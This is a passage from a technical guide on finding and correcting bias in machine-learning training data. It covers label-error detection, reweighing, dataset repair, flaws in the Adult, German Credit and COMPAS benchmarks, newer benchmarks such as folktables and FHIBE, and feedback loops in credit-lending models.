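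change in disparity if record *i* goes ≈ (1/n) × ∇D · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓᵢ.

Here ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of the record's loss with respect to the model's parameters. H⁻¹ converts that gradient into a change in the parameters, accounting for all the other records, and ∇D converts the parameter change into a change in the disparity. A similar formula estimates the effect of changing the record's label.

Suppose a simple model predicts one repayment rate for men and one for women. Its data cover 900 men and 100 women, and 60% of each group repaid. Deleting one woman who defaulted raises the women's rate from 60% to about 60.6%, while deleting one man who defaulted raises the men's rate by only 0.07 percentage points. A single wrong record can distort the predicted rate about nine times as much in the smaller group.

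*Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics* (Adebayo, Hall and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of label errors by flipping labels at random. It mainly measured calibration error, the mismatch between the probabilities a model predicts and how often the outcome occurs. In an income-prediction task, flipping 10% of the test labels changed the measured calibration error by at least 20%, although the model stayed the same. In every dataset, the measured error changed more for the smallest group than for the largest. Flipping 5% of the training labels caused significant changes for small groups. Training methods designed to tolerate wrong labels protected the majority until about a quarter of the labels were wrong, but did not protect the minority.

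Adebayo and colleagues then flipped 10% to 30% of the training labels, ranked the records by their estimated influence on calibration, and checked how many of the top 50 had a flipped label. This ranking did 10–40% better than the alternatives. Ranking records by how badly the model fitted them worked poorly, possibly because models can memorise wrong labels. In another test with 20% of labels wrong, they flipped the labels of the 20% most influential records and briefly continued training. Calibration improved for every group, and most for the smallest.

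That test was easier than real use, since a real team doesn't know what share of its labels is wrong. The errors were also random, unlike a biased manager's, which are consistent. The proof that relabelling helps covers models such as logistic regression but not neural networks. The influence formula measures disparity against the test labels, so if managers overrated men in both the training and the test data, the fair ratings could appear to cause the disparity. It seems safer to use the ranking to decide which labels a person should recheck than to let software flip them.

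Gopher, a free tool, searches for the subsets of training data most responsible for a model's bias and describes each one in terms such as "single women under 25 from one branch". Such a description can be easier to interpret than a list of 50 unrelated records, and the team can take it to someone who knows the branch and might remember that it recorded late payments differently. *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging* (Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) presents the method, which estimates how much of the bias each subset accounts for and uses pruning rules to avoid checking every possible combination. *Generating Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging using Gopher* (Zhu, Pradhan and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates the tool on real cases.

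Estimates for whole subsets need checking, because the effects of deleting single records don't always add up to the effect of deleting them together. In the simple model above, adding the individual influences of the 40 women who defaulted predicts that deleting all their records would raise the women's predicted repayment rate by 24 points, to 84%, but it would actually rise to 100%. The team should retrain without the subset to measure the real effect. Even if a subset is responsible for a disparity, its records may be accurate. Deleting the records of every woman who defaulted would raise the women's predicted repayment rate only by hiding real defaults.

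Two 2022 methods, one by Li and Liu and one by Sattigeri and colleagues, use influence to reweight records instead of deleting them. Adebayo and colleagues report that both could reduce disparities.

### Reweighing and resampling

Reweighing usually starts from simple counts, with no need for influence estimates. Take 1,000 records, of which 300 describe women, 400 have a positive label such as "hired", and 60 describe women with a positive label. If sex and label were unrelated, 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of the records would be women with a positive label, but only 6% are. Each of those 60 records therefore gets the weight

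(0.3 × 0.4) / 0.06 = 2.

| | Records | Number if sex and label were unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, positive | 60 | 120 | 2.00 |
| Women, negative | 240 | 180 | 0.75 |
| Men, positive | 340 | 280 | 0.82 |
| Men, negative | 360 | 420 | 1.17 |

During training, a mistake about a woman who was hired now counts twice. The weighted hiring rate is 40% for both sexes, compared with 20% for women and 49% for men before weighting. Resampling has a similar effect without weights. It draws a new dataset from the old one, so that each hired woman appears about twice on average and some rejected women drop out.

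Neither method adds information. The effective sample size of a weighted set, meaning the number of equally weighted records it is worth, is commonly calculated as (Σw)² / Σw². For the women here, that gives 300² / 375 = 240, so weighting has the same effect as losing 60 women. Larger weights increase the loss. The partial weighting described earlier limits it by not matching the target population exactly. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) suggests trying eleven settings, from full correction to none, and keeping the one with the lowest error on held-out data. The best correction tends to be weaker when the groups are similar.

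Even where equal rates are the right target, they can hide a problem within a group. Suppose half of the 300 women care for children, and only 5 of those 150 were hired, compared with 55 of the other 150. After reweighing, the carers' share of the women falls from 50% to 40%, because most of the doubled records belong to women who aren't carers. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes this as a debiasing paradox, in which a correction for one group makes an under-represented part of it less visible. Rechecking intersectional groups after the correction would reveal the problem, if the data identifies carers.

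### Repairing features and generating records

Feldman and colleagues change the features rather than the labels, so that a model can no longer tell from the features which group a person belongs to. Suppose a woman who scored 70 on an aptitude test and a man who scored 80 each did better than 90% of their own sex. A full repair could give both 75. A half repair would give her 72.5 and him 77.5, which preserves more of the original information.

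One way to test repaired features is to try to predict people's groups from them. If a model selects 50% of the majority and 40% of the minority, its impact ratio is 0.8. Guessing that everyone selected belongs to the majority, and everyone else to the minority, would be wrong for 50% of the majority and 40% of the minority, an average error of 45%. So if no program can guess people's groups from the repaired features with an average error of 45% or less, no model that uses those features and selects 40% of the minority can have an impact ratio as low as 0.8. In practice, the test depends on how good the guessing program is.

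A repair that treats each feature separately can also leave clues to sex or race in combinations of features. The lender or employer has to repair new applicants' features too, which requires knowing each applicant's sex or race when it makes the decision. As with separate cut-offs, the law may not allow that.

Causal repair is more selective. In *Interventional Fairness*, Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) repair a dataset whose features have been sorted into those that may legitimately affect the outcome and those that may not. A lender might treat income as legitimate but not postcode. The algorithm adds or deletes records until the label no longer depends on postcode among people with the same income. This keeps differences that the lender considers relevant, but people can disagree about which group each feature belongs in.

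Synthetic records can enlarge a small group, but they don't add information about it. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) found that with neural networks, generating synthetic data sometimes increased the privacy risk for subgroups. Reweighing reliably improved fairness and made small but stable improvements in privacy, so it is a sensible first thing to try.

### Adding and deleting real records

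A team can look for real records instead of inventing them. Scarone uses an integer program, an optimisation problem whose answers must be whole numbers, to calculate how many records to add or delete for each combination of group and label. The program makes as few changes as possible while keeping every group's label rate within a chosen tolerance of the overall rate. The user can also set a budget, different costs for adding and deleting, and a minimum number of records for each combination.

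The tolerance is the largest Uniform Bias allowed in either direction. Plotting the number of changes against it gives what Scarone calls the "price of fairness." The figures below are for the 1,000 records above, if the team's only change is to add women with positive labels.

| Tolerance | Records to add |
|---|---|
| 0 | 167 |
| 5% | 135 |
| 10% | 109 |
| 20% | 71 |

Deleting records can reduce the number of additions needed, because it lowers the rate that the disadvantaged group has to reach. If the team deletes 100 hired men and adds 100 hired women, both sexes have a hiring rate of exactly 40%. That takes 67 fewer additions than the 167 in the table, but 33 more changes in total. It may still be less work, since deleting a record takes almost no effort and finding a suitable new one may be difficult.

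Scarone reports a larger reduction in additions on Adult. With a tolerance of 5%, the program needed 4,201 additions, or only 1,599 if it could also delete 1,059 men with high incomes. These figures are hard to reconcile with the data. Adult contains 16,192 women, of whom 1,769 have high incomes. Even if all 1,599 new records described women with high incomes, only 19% of women would have that label, against 25% of everyone. That gap is a Uniform Bias of about 0.24. The example illustrates that deletions can help, but a team should run its own calculation before it sets a budget.

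Minimum counts are essential because a dataset of five men and five women, with two positive labels in each group, is balanced but almost useless for training. The program left only 24 credit-card records in the run mentioned earlier because Scarone had asked for the smallest possible dataset and set no minimum counts. With the same goal on Adult, the program deleted records and added none at every tolerance. Minimising the number of changes instead kept much more of the data, and the choice of goal mattered more than the tolerance.

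Ordinary data cleaning can also delete too many of one group's records. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *The Cost of Representation by Subset Repairs*, took American census data in which 20% of people had a disability, and made errors four times as common in disabled people's records as in the others. They then deleted as few records as possible to remove all contradictions, such as one state appearing in two regions. This kept 64.25% of the records, but the share of disabled people fell to 9%. A faster approximate method deleted every disabled person's record. Keeping the share at 20% left only 34.25% of the records. When errors are this unequal between groups, correcting the contradictory records at the source is probably worth the expense.

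Finding records to add can be just as hard. To balance a version of COMPAS by sex and race, Scarone and colleagues needed to add 11,621 records, including 7,934 of non-white men with low risk scores, to the existing 60,798. That many such men must exist, and a team must obtain their records without introducing some new difference between the added records and the originals. If all the extra high-income women in a dataset come from one city, for example, a model may learn to recognise the city. Scarone and colleagues tested their method by splitting each dataset at random and treating one part as the outside source, so their experiments couldn't detect this problem.

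### Correcting the data, the training or the decisions

A team can also address a disparity without changing the data. It can change the training objective, for example by adding a penalty for disparity. Or it can train the model normally and then adjust its decisions, for example by using a different cut-off for each group.

Leaving out the sensitive attributes is not a substitute for any of these. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026) trained four types of model to predict which patients would stay in treatment for opioid addiction. Without the sensitive attributes, the models performed about as well overall and the gaps between groups persisted, probably because other features served as proxies. Three mitigation methods substantially reduced the gaps in recall.

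Islam, Fariha and colleagues (2022) provide the most useful comparison in *Through the Data Management Lens*. They tested 18 variants of 13 methods on Adult, COMPAS and a German credit dataset, then repeated the COMPAS tests after adding errors to the training data. The errors affected half of the African-American defendants and a tenth of everyone else. In one version, they swapped the values for age and number of prior convictions. In another, they distorted both values, and in a third, they removed some entries for race and reoffending and filled the gaps with standard software.

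| | Correct the data | Change the training | Change the decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works with any type of model | Yes, but results vary | No | Yes |
| Needs each applicant's group at decision time | For some feature repairs | Usually not | Usually |
| Accuracy with the original data | About the same as changing the training | About the same as correcting the data | 2–5% lower on average |
| Effect of damaged training data | Accuracy mostly 5–10% lower | Accuracy mostly 5–10% lower | Little effect from errors in age or convictions; 2–5% lower accuracy when race and outcomes had gaps |

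Every method improved the fairness measure it targeted, but its effect on other measures was unpredictable. The loss of accuracy depended on the size of the original gap. On the Adult dataset, an ordinary model had nearly equal error rates across groups but very unequal selection rates, so methods that equalised selection rates reduced accuracy more than most methods that equalised error rates.

Correcting the data works best when the target is equal selection rates. It can't easily equalise recall or precision, because nobody knows the model's mistakes until after training. The results also varied noticeably between five types of model trained on the same repaired data, so a team that changes its model should test the correction again. Causal repairs consistently reduced the estimated causal effect of sex or race on the predictions, while other methods often made it worse. However, causal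 repairs took much longer to run.

Changing the decisions was least affected by damaged data because it doesn't use most of the features. But without those features, it can't account for how similar two people are, so people who differ only in race or sex often get different decisions. It also needs accurate records of group membership and outcomes. When these records had gaps, the methods scored 5–10% worse on the fairness measures they were meant to improve.

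Methods aimed at equal selection rates mostly stayed within 5% of their original fairness score on damaged data, while those aimed at equal error rates lost 8–20%. Equal selection rates aren't necessarily the better target, though, since an employer can meet that target and still select the wrong women. Islam and colleagues suggest combining fairness repairs with ordinary data cleaning, which seems sensible given how much the data errors mattered.

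### Gains that disappear

Some corrections look successful only because the original model was a poor baseline. If a hospital's training data underrepresents a minority, a fairness constraint may improve accuracy for the hospital's patients simply by giving the minority more weight. Asiaee and Aryan show that this gain can vanish when the baseline is a model trained on properly weighted data, and confirm this on the Adult and COMPAS datasets. A team should therefore correct the group proportions first and then measure what the fairness constraint adds.

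Some of these gains are real. Asiaee and Aryan cite a proof by Blum and Stangl that requiring equal recall can sometimes recover the best possible model when the training data mislabels a disadvantaged group more often or leaves out too many of its successful members. The earlier experiments with wrong labels had the opposite result, so a team needs to know what kind of error its data has before relying on this method.

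A gap can also shrink because the model gets worse for everyone. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* found that differential privacy, which adds random noise to hide each person's contribution to the training data, often made groups' results more similar mainly because every group lost accuracy. Reporting each group's error rates before and after the correction, as well as the gap between groups, makes this easy to spot.

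A correction can lower measured accuracy without making the model worse. Feldman and colleagues point out that if a model was accurate because it reproduced past discrimination, lower accuracy may be what a correction should produce. Distinguishing this from ordinary damage to the model requires independently checked test labels.

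## Choosing benchmarks and test data

Test data must meet five requirements before anyone can rely on a claim about bias. The labels must have been checked, and the tester must know where the records came from and how people prepared them. The data must include enough records from each group, because error rates calculated from few records are very uncertain. The model must not have been trained on the same records, or it could score well by memorising them. Finally, the people in the data must resemble those the system will serve.

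Most published methods for reducing bias were developed on data that fall well short of this. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 558 articles on fairness from 2014 to mid-2021. The articles used 226 datasets, but more than 100 appeared only once. Adult appeared in 118 articles, COMPAS in 81 and German Credit in 35. Many of the experiments described earlier also used these datasets.

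### Three datasets and their faults

| | Adult | German Credit | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | US workers surveyed in 1994 | Borrowers at one German bank, 1973–1975 | Defendants in one Florida county, 2013–2014 |
| Label | Earned over $50,000 a year | Paid every instalment on time | Jailed for a new offence within two years |
| Origin | Documentation names only the "1994 Census database" | Known, but the original documentation has the wrong codes | Several public records, matched by name and date of birth |
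| Main fault | An extreme income threshold | Sex cannot be recovered | Too many reoffenders, and arrests stand in for offences |

**Adult.** *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) traced the dataset to a census survey and rebuilt it with exact incomes. The dataset's income threshold, $50,000, was nearly twice the median income in 1994. About 76% of people earned less than that, as did 88% of Black people and 89% of women. A model that predicts "low income" for everyone is therefore more accurate for Black people and women than overall. An ordinary model has the same pattern, with an accuracy of 85% overall, 91.4% for Black people and 92.7% for women. Someone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the model favours the disadvantaged groups.

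The income threshold also affects how much fairness appears to reduce accuracy. Ding and colleagues varied it between $6,000 and about $70,000 and applied three methods for equalising selection rates. The methods reduced accuracy much more near $25,000 than near $50,000. A researcher could conclude from Adult that equalising selection rates reduces accuracy only slightly, and reach the opposite conclusion from the same people with a threshold near the median.

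The original documentation for the German Credit dataset implies that more than 96% of the borrowers were foreign workers. Ulrike Grömping showed in 2019 that the codes for this field are reversed, and published a corrected version called South German Credit. The error reverses the direction of any gap between foreign workers and other borrowers but doesn't change its size, so a model that appears to favour foreign workers under the original codes actually favours everyone else.

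The fault in the sex and marital status field is worse because nobody can correct it. One code covers both women who are or have been married and single men. Suppose the code covers 100 of these women and 200 single men, and a model approves 80% of the women and 50% of the men. A researcher who reads the code as "female" will report an approval rate of 60% for women. If the rate for everyone else is 70%, the model will appear to discriminate against women even though it approves these women at the highest rate. In a later review of how researchers use such data, 10 of 22 papers on German Credit claimed to extract sex from it. Guha and colleagues dropped the foreign-worker field as unclear but still derived sex from the sex and marital status field, so their German Credit results by sex are not reliable evidence about women.

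ProPublica compiled its COMPAS dataset to study who reoffended within two years of a risk assessment. It collected records up to the end of March 2016, so it should have dropped everyone assessed after 1 April 2014. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica dropped only those who had not reoffended. The 998 reoffenders it wrongly kept raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%.

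The inflated reoffending rate in ProPublica's file barely affects false positive and false negative rates, but it does affect precision. Suppose a model flags 60% of reoffenders and 30% of other defendants. Its precision is 62% at the inflated rate and 53% at the corrected rate. A court that required 60% precision would therefore accept the model if it were tested on ProPublica's file but reject it if it were tested on the corrected file.

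A deeper problem is that the label records arrests rather than reoffending. In a hypothetical example, 40 of every 100 defendants reoffend in each of two neighbourhoods, and a perfect model flags exactly those people. Police arrest 36 of the 40 in the first neighbourhood but only 20 in the second. Measured against arrests, the model's false positive rate is 4/64 = 6% in the first and 20/80 = 25% in the second, so it would appear biased against people in the less heavily policed area.

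Researchers continue to use all three datasets. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a proposed format for documenting bias-mitigation methods, calls them inappropriate for benchmarking such methods, but *FairSHAP* (2025), published the same month, uses all three in its experiments. One defensible reason to use them is to compare results with older work. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) reports results on COMPAS only for this purpose and warns that reliable ground truth doesn't exist. Buyers should be sceptical when a vendor offers such results as evidence that a lending or hiring model is fair.

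### The folktables census tasks

Ding and colleagues built replacements for the Adult dataset from the American Community Survey, which about 3.5 million US households receive each year and must answer by law. Their free software package, folktables, provides five prediction tasks. The table gives figures for 2018.

| Prediction | People included | Records | Accuracy of always guessing the commoner answer | Accuracy of a good model |
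|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000 | Workers over 16 earning at least $100 | 1,664,500 | 63.1% | 79.7% |
| Public health insurance | Under 65, income below $30,000 | 1,138,289 | 70.2% | 78.5% |
| Same address as a year ago | Aged 18 to 35 | 620,937 | 73.6% | 75.7% |
| Employed | Aged 16 to 90 | 3,236,107 | 56.7% | 78.5% |
| Commute over 20 minutes | Workers over 16 | 1,466,648 | 56.3% | 65.0% |

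Each task comes in 255 versions, one for each of the 50 states and Puerto Rico in each year from 2014 to 2018. Researchers can therefore test whether a result from one state holds in others, and it often doesn't. On the income task, using different cut-offs for different groups to equalise selection rates reduced accuracy by less than 1% in some states and by nearly 5% in others. A model adjusted to select Black and white people at equal rates in one state could select them at substantially different rates in another. Results varied less over time. Models trained on 2014 data were somewhat less accurate on 2018 data, but the gap between groups hardly changed.

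More data did not close the gap between white and Black people. In the rebuilt 1994 file of 49,531 people, a model correctly identified 58.0% of white people and 46.5% of Black people who earned more than $50,000. With 1.6 million records from 2018, the figures were 66.5% and 51.7%, and the gap grew from 11.5 points to 14.8. The two results are not fully comparable, because an income of $50,000 was much less exceptional by 2018.

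The tasks have a clear origin and plenty of records, but they cover only the United States, and no organisation makes decisions by predicting commuting times. They are useful for testing whether a method is robust, but they are poor evidence about any particular lender. They are also ageing. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tests on 120 fairness tasks, all built from the 2018 survey.

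### FHIBE, a benchmark built on consent

Researchers built most older image benchmarks by scraping photographs from the web without asking the people in them, and often guessed those people's race and gender. Sony AI created the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) to avoid these problems. It contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 adults from 81 countries and areas (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025, *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*).

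Recruiters for Sony's image dataset had to explain the risks, including deepfakes, before anyone signed a consent form. Participants can withdraw at any time and keep their payment. According to the *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), Sony promises to handle withdrawal requests within 30 days and tells every user of the dataset to delete the old version. Sony also used an image generator to paint over bystanders who had not consented.

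The people in the photographs reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone. Annotators marked 33 points on the face and body and outlined 28 categories, such as "left arm" or "jewellery". The records also include the camera, lighting and weather. With this much detail, a tester can look for the cause of a gap as well as its size:

- Face detectors worked better on people who use "she" than on people who use "he". For one detector, baldness among the men explained part of the gap.
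- Face verification was less accurate for people who use "she", which the researchers traced to more varied hairstyles. A developer could address that without collecting more photographs of women.
- Software that labels the parts of a face did worse on older people, largely because it handled grey and white facial hair badly.
- CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, gave a gender-neutral label to 69% of people who use "he" but only 38% of those who use "she".

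Tests on FACET, an image dataset collected without consent, found that software detected people with lighter skin more accurately, but later tests on FHIBE found the reverse. Xiang and colleagues found that one detector's accuracy depended on how much of the body was visible, and that it had no significant skin-tone gap among images with most of the body in view. The two benchmarks may therefore differ in how people posed, and neither result alone would justify a general claim about skin tone.

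FHIBE has limits as a test set. It defines 1,234 intersectional groups by age, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone, but the median group has only nine images, and older people are underrepresented. Many models scored better on FHIBE than on scraped images, probably because its subjects are usually centred in the picture, so tests on it may understate errors in real use. The licence forbids using it to train ordinary models or to evaluate certain high-risk applications in settings such as work, education and immigration. A company selling video-interview software should check those terms before planning tests with FHIBE.

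### Testing methods on many datasets

A method that works on one dataset may fail on another, so the best recent benchmarks use dozens. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) present FairGround, a collection of 44 datasets with software that loads and prepares them in a standard way. They combined the datasets with different sensitive attributes to get 136 scenarios, then ran seven bias-reduction methods and an ordinary model five times on each, producing 5,440 models.

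No method consistently performed best, and in many cases the change in scores was negligible, at 0.01 or less. Learning Fair Representations, which recodes the features to hide group membership, often ranked well but sometimes failed to produce a usable model. Adversarial debiasing, which trains a model against a second one trained to predict people's groups, also tended to rank well but often reduced accuracy sharply. For every method, the results depended partly on how well the other features predicted the sensitive attribute, which a team can measure in its own data before choosing a method.

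FairGround also offers smaller collections for teams that can't test on everything. The software adds one scenario at a time, choosing the one on which the methods' results correlate least with their results on the scenarios already included. But the corpus still has some old problems, since nearly 60% of its datasets come from the United States and it includes Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. For these experiments, the software reduced each sensitive attribute to a majority and a minority, so readers can learn little from the results about any single small group.

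Benchmarks for data work are less developed. The closest is FairPrep, introduced in *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025), which runs methods that alter training data through a standard pipeline and reports the accuracy and fairness of the resulting models. It measures the effect of a repair on the model, but not whether the repaired records are closer to the truth. Guha and colleagues explain that this is hard to measure because publishers remove names from fairness datasets to protect privacy, so nobody can check the records with the people they describe.

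### How preparation changes the winner

Two researchers who prepare the same dataset differently can recommend different models. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) reviewed 280 experiments in 142 papers. In half of the experiments that involved prediction, readers could not tell, or had to guess, which features the researchers had used. Only 39% had source code available.

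The review covered 69 papers that used COMPAS, and 59 of them gave enough information to reconstruct how they had handled race. Of these, 38 deleted some racial groups, 20 merged groups and one kept the data as it was. None of the other 58 kept Asian or Native American defendants as separate groups, so a method could have treated either group badly without anyone noticing.

The researchers measured the effect on results using Bank, a dataset of telemarketing calls by a Portuguese bank. Across nine papers, it had been prepared in seven ways, which differed in the version of the file, the sensitive attribute (age, job or marital status) and the cut-off points for age groups. The researchers trained 13 models on each of the seven prepared datasets and ranked them, first by F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and then by equalised odds, which requires equal recall and equal false positive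 rates across groups.

Agreement between the rankings on different versions, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, averaged 0.747 for F1 but only 0.04 for equalised odds. In one comparison, the second-fairest model on one version was the second-least fair on another. The rankings of methods designed to improve fairness were similarly unstable.

Some of this instability is unsurprising. A model that treats age groups alike won't necessarily treat married and single people alike, so versions with different sensitive attributes test for different biases. The models' fairness scores were also closer together than their F1 scores, so small changes could more easily reorder them. Even so, a claim that a model is "the fairest on Bank" means little without the exact groups and preparation steps.

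### Building an in-house test set

Most real uses will not have a matching public benchmark. A lender that wants to test a model for self-employed applicants in one region, for example, will probably have to build its own test set.

1. **Write down the claim.** It might be that the model approves good borrowers among women and men at rates within five points of each other. Then calculate how many records of each group the test needs.
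2. **Sample the people the system will serve.** Draw applicants at random from a period after the training data ends, and take extra from small groups. If a group makes up 5% of applicants but half of the test set, and the model is wrong about 20% of them and 10% of everyone else, the raw error rate is 15%. Weighting the groups by their true shares gives the correct figure, 10.5%.
3. **Get outcomes from an independent source.** For ratings, ask new raters who can't see the originals. To learn whether refused applicants would have repaid, a lender could approve a random share of those just below the cut-off and accept some extra losses. That would still reveal nothing about applicants far below it.
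4. **Record groups in full detail.** Ask people directly where the law allows, and keep the original categories. Analysts can merge groups later for a particular calculation, but they can't separate groups that someone merged at the start.
5. **Keep the test set apart.** Put all of a person's records on the same side of the split, search for near-duplicates, and give the file to someone outside the modelling team.
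6. **Check the records, then count the groups again.** Sony collected 28,703 images to end up with 10,318. It removed 3,848 because it suspected that people had submitted photographs of someone else, and those removals fell more heavily on older people and people with lighter skin. A lender should expect losses too, and may need to recruit more people from the groups that shrink.
7. **Fix the preparation before seeing results.** The researchers behind *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (2026) chose 21 datasets from 105 candidates by fixed rules before they trained any fairness method. A lender can do the same with its exclusions, age bands and treatment of blanks. It should then repeat the test with other reasonable choices and report whether a different model comes out best.
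8. **Keep part of the set sealed.** A team that uses test results to choose between models needs fresh records for the final check. A portion that nobody opens until the final model is ready provides them, but only once.

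## Monitoring the data after deployment

After a lender deploys a model, it usually retrains the model on the loans it has made since. The lender learns whether applicants repay only if it approves them, so today's decisions determine which outcomes the next model can learn from. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) warns that testing a model on a different population from the one it will serve can be highly misleading, especially for fairness measures. Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act requires providers to limit feedback loops like this, at least in systems that keep learning after release.

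Errors against a group tend to last longer than errors in its favour. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 20%, and its model predicts a 30% risk for market traders, whose true risk is 10%. The lender approves none of them, so it gets no new records on them and never discovers the error. If the model instead predicted a 10% risk for a group whose true risk was 30%, the lender would approve them, see the losses and correct the model.

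### One lender's random sample

Few lenders learn whether the applicants they refuse would have repaid. Monedo, which made small loans in Spain, approved 1,967 applications at random, including ones it would normally have refused. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) report in *Fighting Sampling Bias* that 66% of these loans went bad, meaning the borrower missed payments for at least three consecutive months. Among the 39,579 loans Monedo had accepted in the usual way, the figure was 39%. Monedo had historically accepted 20–40% of applicants, so these figures imply that about 73–84% of loans to the people it refused would have gone bad.

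This is a case of biased data at a working lender, but the researchers did not compare groups of borrowers. Obermeyer and colleagues studied a clearer case of a disparity found after deployment, in software that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so a monthly report on its accuracy would not have revealed the disparity.

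### Ten rounds of simulated lending

Scarone simulated a bank that retrains its model over ten rounds of lending. The simulation used three datasets that *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction* (Scarone and Baeza-Yates, 2025) had also used. Default covers 30,000 credit customers in Taiwan, and the other two cover borrowers from the peer-to-peer lenders PPDai in China and LendingClub in the United States.

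The bank first trains a model on a random sample of people whose outcomes it knows. In each round, a random batch of new applicants arrives. The bank approves those the model predicts will repay, observes whether they do, and retrains the model. Scarone compared seven ways of treating the rejected applicants. Five are forms of reject inference, which means estimating the outcomes the lender never saw.

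| Strategy | Treatment of rejected applicants |
|---|---|
| Biased | Leave them out |
| Oracle | Use their true outcomes, which no real lender knows |
| Simple extrapolation | Label them with the model's own predictions |
| Parceling | Group them by score and label a chosen share of each group as defaulters |
| Fuzzy augmentation | Enter each person twice, as a repayer and as a defaulter, weighted by the predicted risk |
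| Shallow self-learning | Label only those whose outcome a simpler model predicts most confidently |
| Twins | Combine a model of repayment with a model of who gets accepted |

In the Default dataset, 22.0% of people defaulted. After ten rounds, leaving out rejected applicants had lowered the default rate in the training data to 17.1%, while simple extrapolation had raised it to 26.8%. Fuzzy augmentation and Twins stayed as close to 22.0% as the oracle did. Yet simple extrapolation had the highest accuracy and recall of all seven strategies, including the oracle, which had the best data. This was true with both types of model and on all three datasets.

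To see how this can happen, suppose that 220 of 1,000 applicants would default. The model rejects 150 people, of whom 100 would have defaulted and 50 would have repaid. The table scores these same decisions against the labels each strategy would record. Recall here means the share of recorded defaulters whom the model rejected.

| Strategy | Recorded default rate | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
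| Biased | 120/850 = 14% | 730/850 = 86% | 0/120 = 0% |
| Oracle | 220/1,000 = 22% | 830/1,000 = 83% | 100/220 = 45% |
| Simple extrapolation | 270/1,000 = 27% | 880/1,000 = 88% | 150/270 = 56% |

Simple extrapolation records all 150 rejected applicants as defaulters, so every rejection counts as correct, including the 50 that were mistakes. The next model then learns that people like those 50 default. These labels are also easier to learn than real people's behavior because a model produced them.

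Scarone therefore recommends tracking the default rate in the training data and a measure called Kickout, which is the share of rejected applicants who would have defaulted minus the share who would have repaid, or (100 − 50)/150 = 0.33 in the example. Kickout derives from Kozodoi (2019), *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*. *Balancing Performance and Inclusion* also found a trade-off between ordinary predictive performance and this kind of measure. But a lender can't calculate Kickout from its normal records, because the calculation requires the true outcomes of rejected applicants.

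Scarone reports the simulation's results for all applicants together, so they don't show which groups lose most. Everyone in the three datasets had already received credit from a real lender, so the applicants rejected in the simulation were probably safer borrowers than those whom real lenders reject.

Monedo's random sample provides a check against real outcomes. Kozodoi and colleagues tested nine ways of correcting for rejected applicants, and only four ranked better overall than ignoring those applicants. When rejected applicants were ignored, 23.9% of approved loans were bad. One method close to simple extrapolation raised this share slightly, to 24.6%, while the best method, an extension of shallow self-learning, lowered it to 22.1%.

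All such methods need assumptions that the lender's own records can't confirm. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examined 9,780 applications to a German bank, which had accepted 4,000, of which 169 defaulted. It concluded that the data do not identify what reject inference is supposed to correct. The same risk exists in payment fraud, where *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions against treating inferred outcomes for blocked payments as true labels, since they can carry over the old system's bias.

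Kozodoi and colleagues had more success correcting how the model was tested than correcting its training data. Their method randomly assigns each rejected applicant an outcome based on their estimated risk, calculates the model's performance, and averages the results over many draws. The method reduced the typical error in forecasting the share of bad loans from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3, but it still depends on a reasonable estimate of the rejected applicants' risk.

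### Approving some of the people the model rejects

Controlled exploration replaces these estimates with real outcomes. The lender approves a random fraction of the applicants its model rejects and sees who repays. On Default, approving all rejected applicants reduced accuracy by only 1.5% and raised Kickout by 16%. *The Illusion of Improvement* (Scarone and Baeza-Yates, 2026) reports that approving 2–5% was enough to diagnose the severity of the feedback loop "at near-zero cost".

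That loss is in accuracy, but the lender would also lose money. If a lender would normally reject 10,000 applicants a year but approves 3% of them, it makes 300 extra loans. At a default rate of 78%, in the middle of the range implied for Monedo, 234 of the borrowers would default. With an average loss of €600 each, the lender would lose about €140,000, less some interest from the other 66. It would also learn little about small groups, because a group that makes up 5% of these applicants would receive about 15 loans, far too few to estimate its default rate.

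*Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) suggests limiting how often a lender explores and how far below the cut-off it goes. A lender could also start with a very small loan or a card with a low limit. This is cheaper, but someone who repays €100 may still default on €5,000.

EU law may rule out much of this exploration. *Directive 2023/2225* (2023), on consumer credit, has applied since 20 November 2026. Its Article 18(6), reproduced by Lawplayer, allows lenders to grant credit only where their assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to meet the obligations. The EU's mortgage directive has the same rule in its chapter on *Creditworthiness Assessment*. A lender that refuses people with a 25% risk because they are unprofitable could probably approve some of them, since they are still likely to repay. Deliberately lending to people with a predicted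 risk of 78% looks much harder to defend, so lenders may learn least about the applicants with the highest predicted risk.

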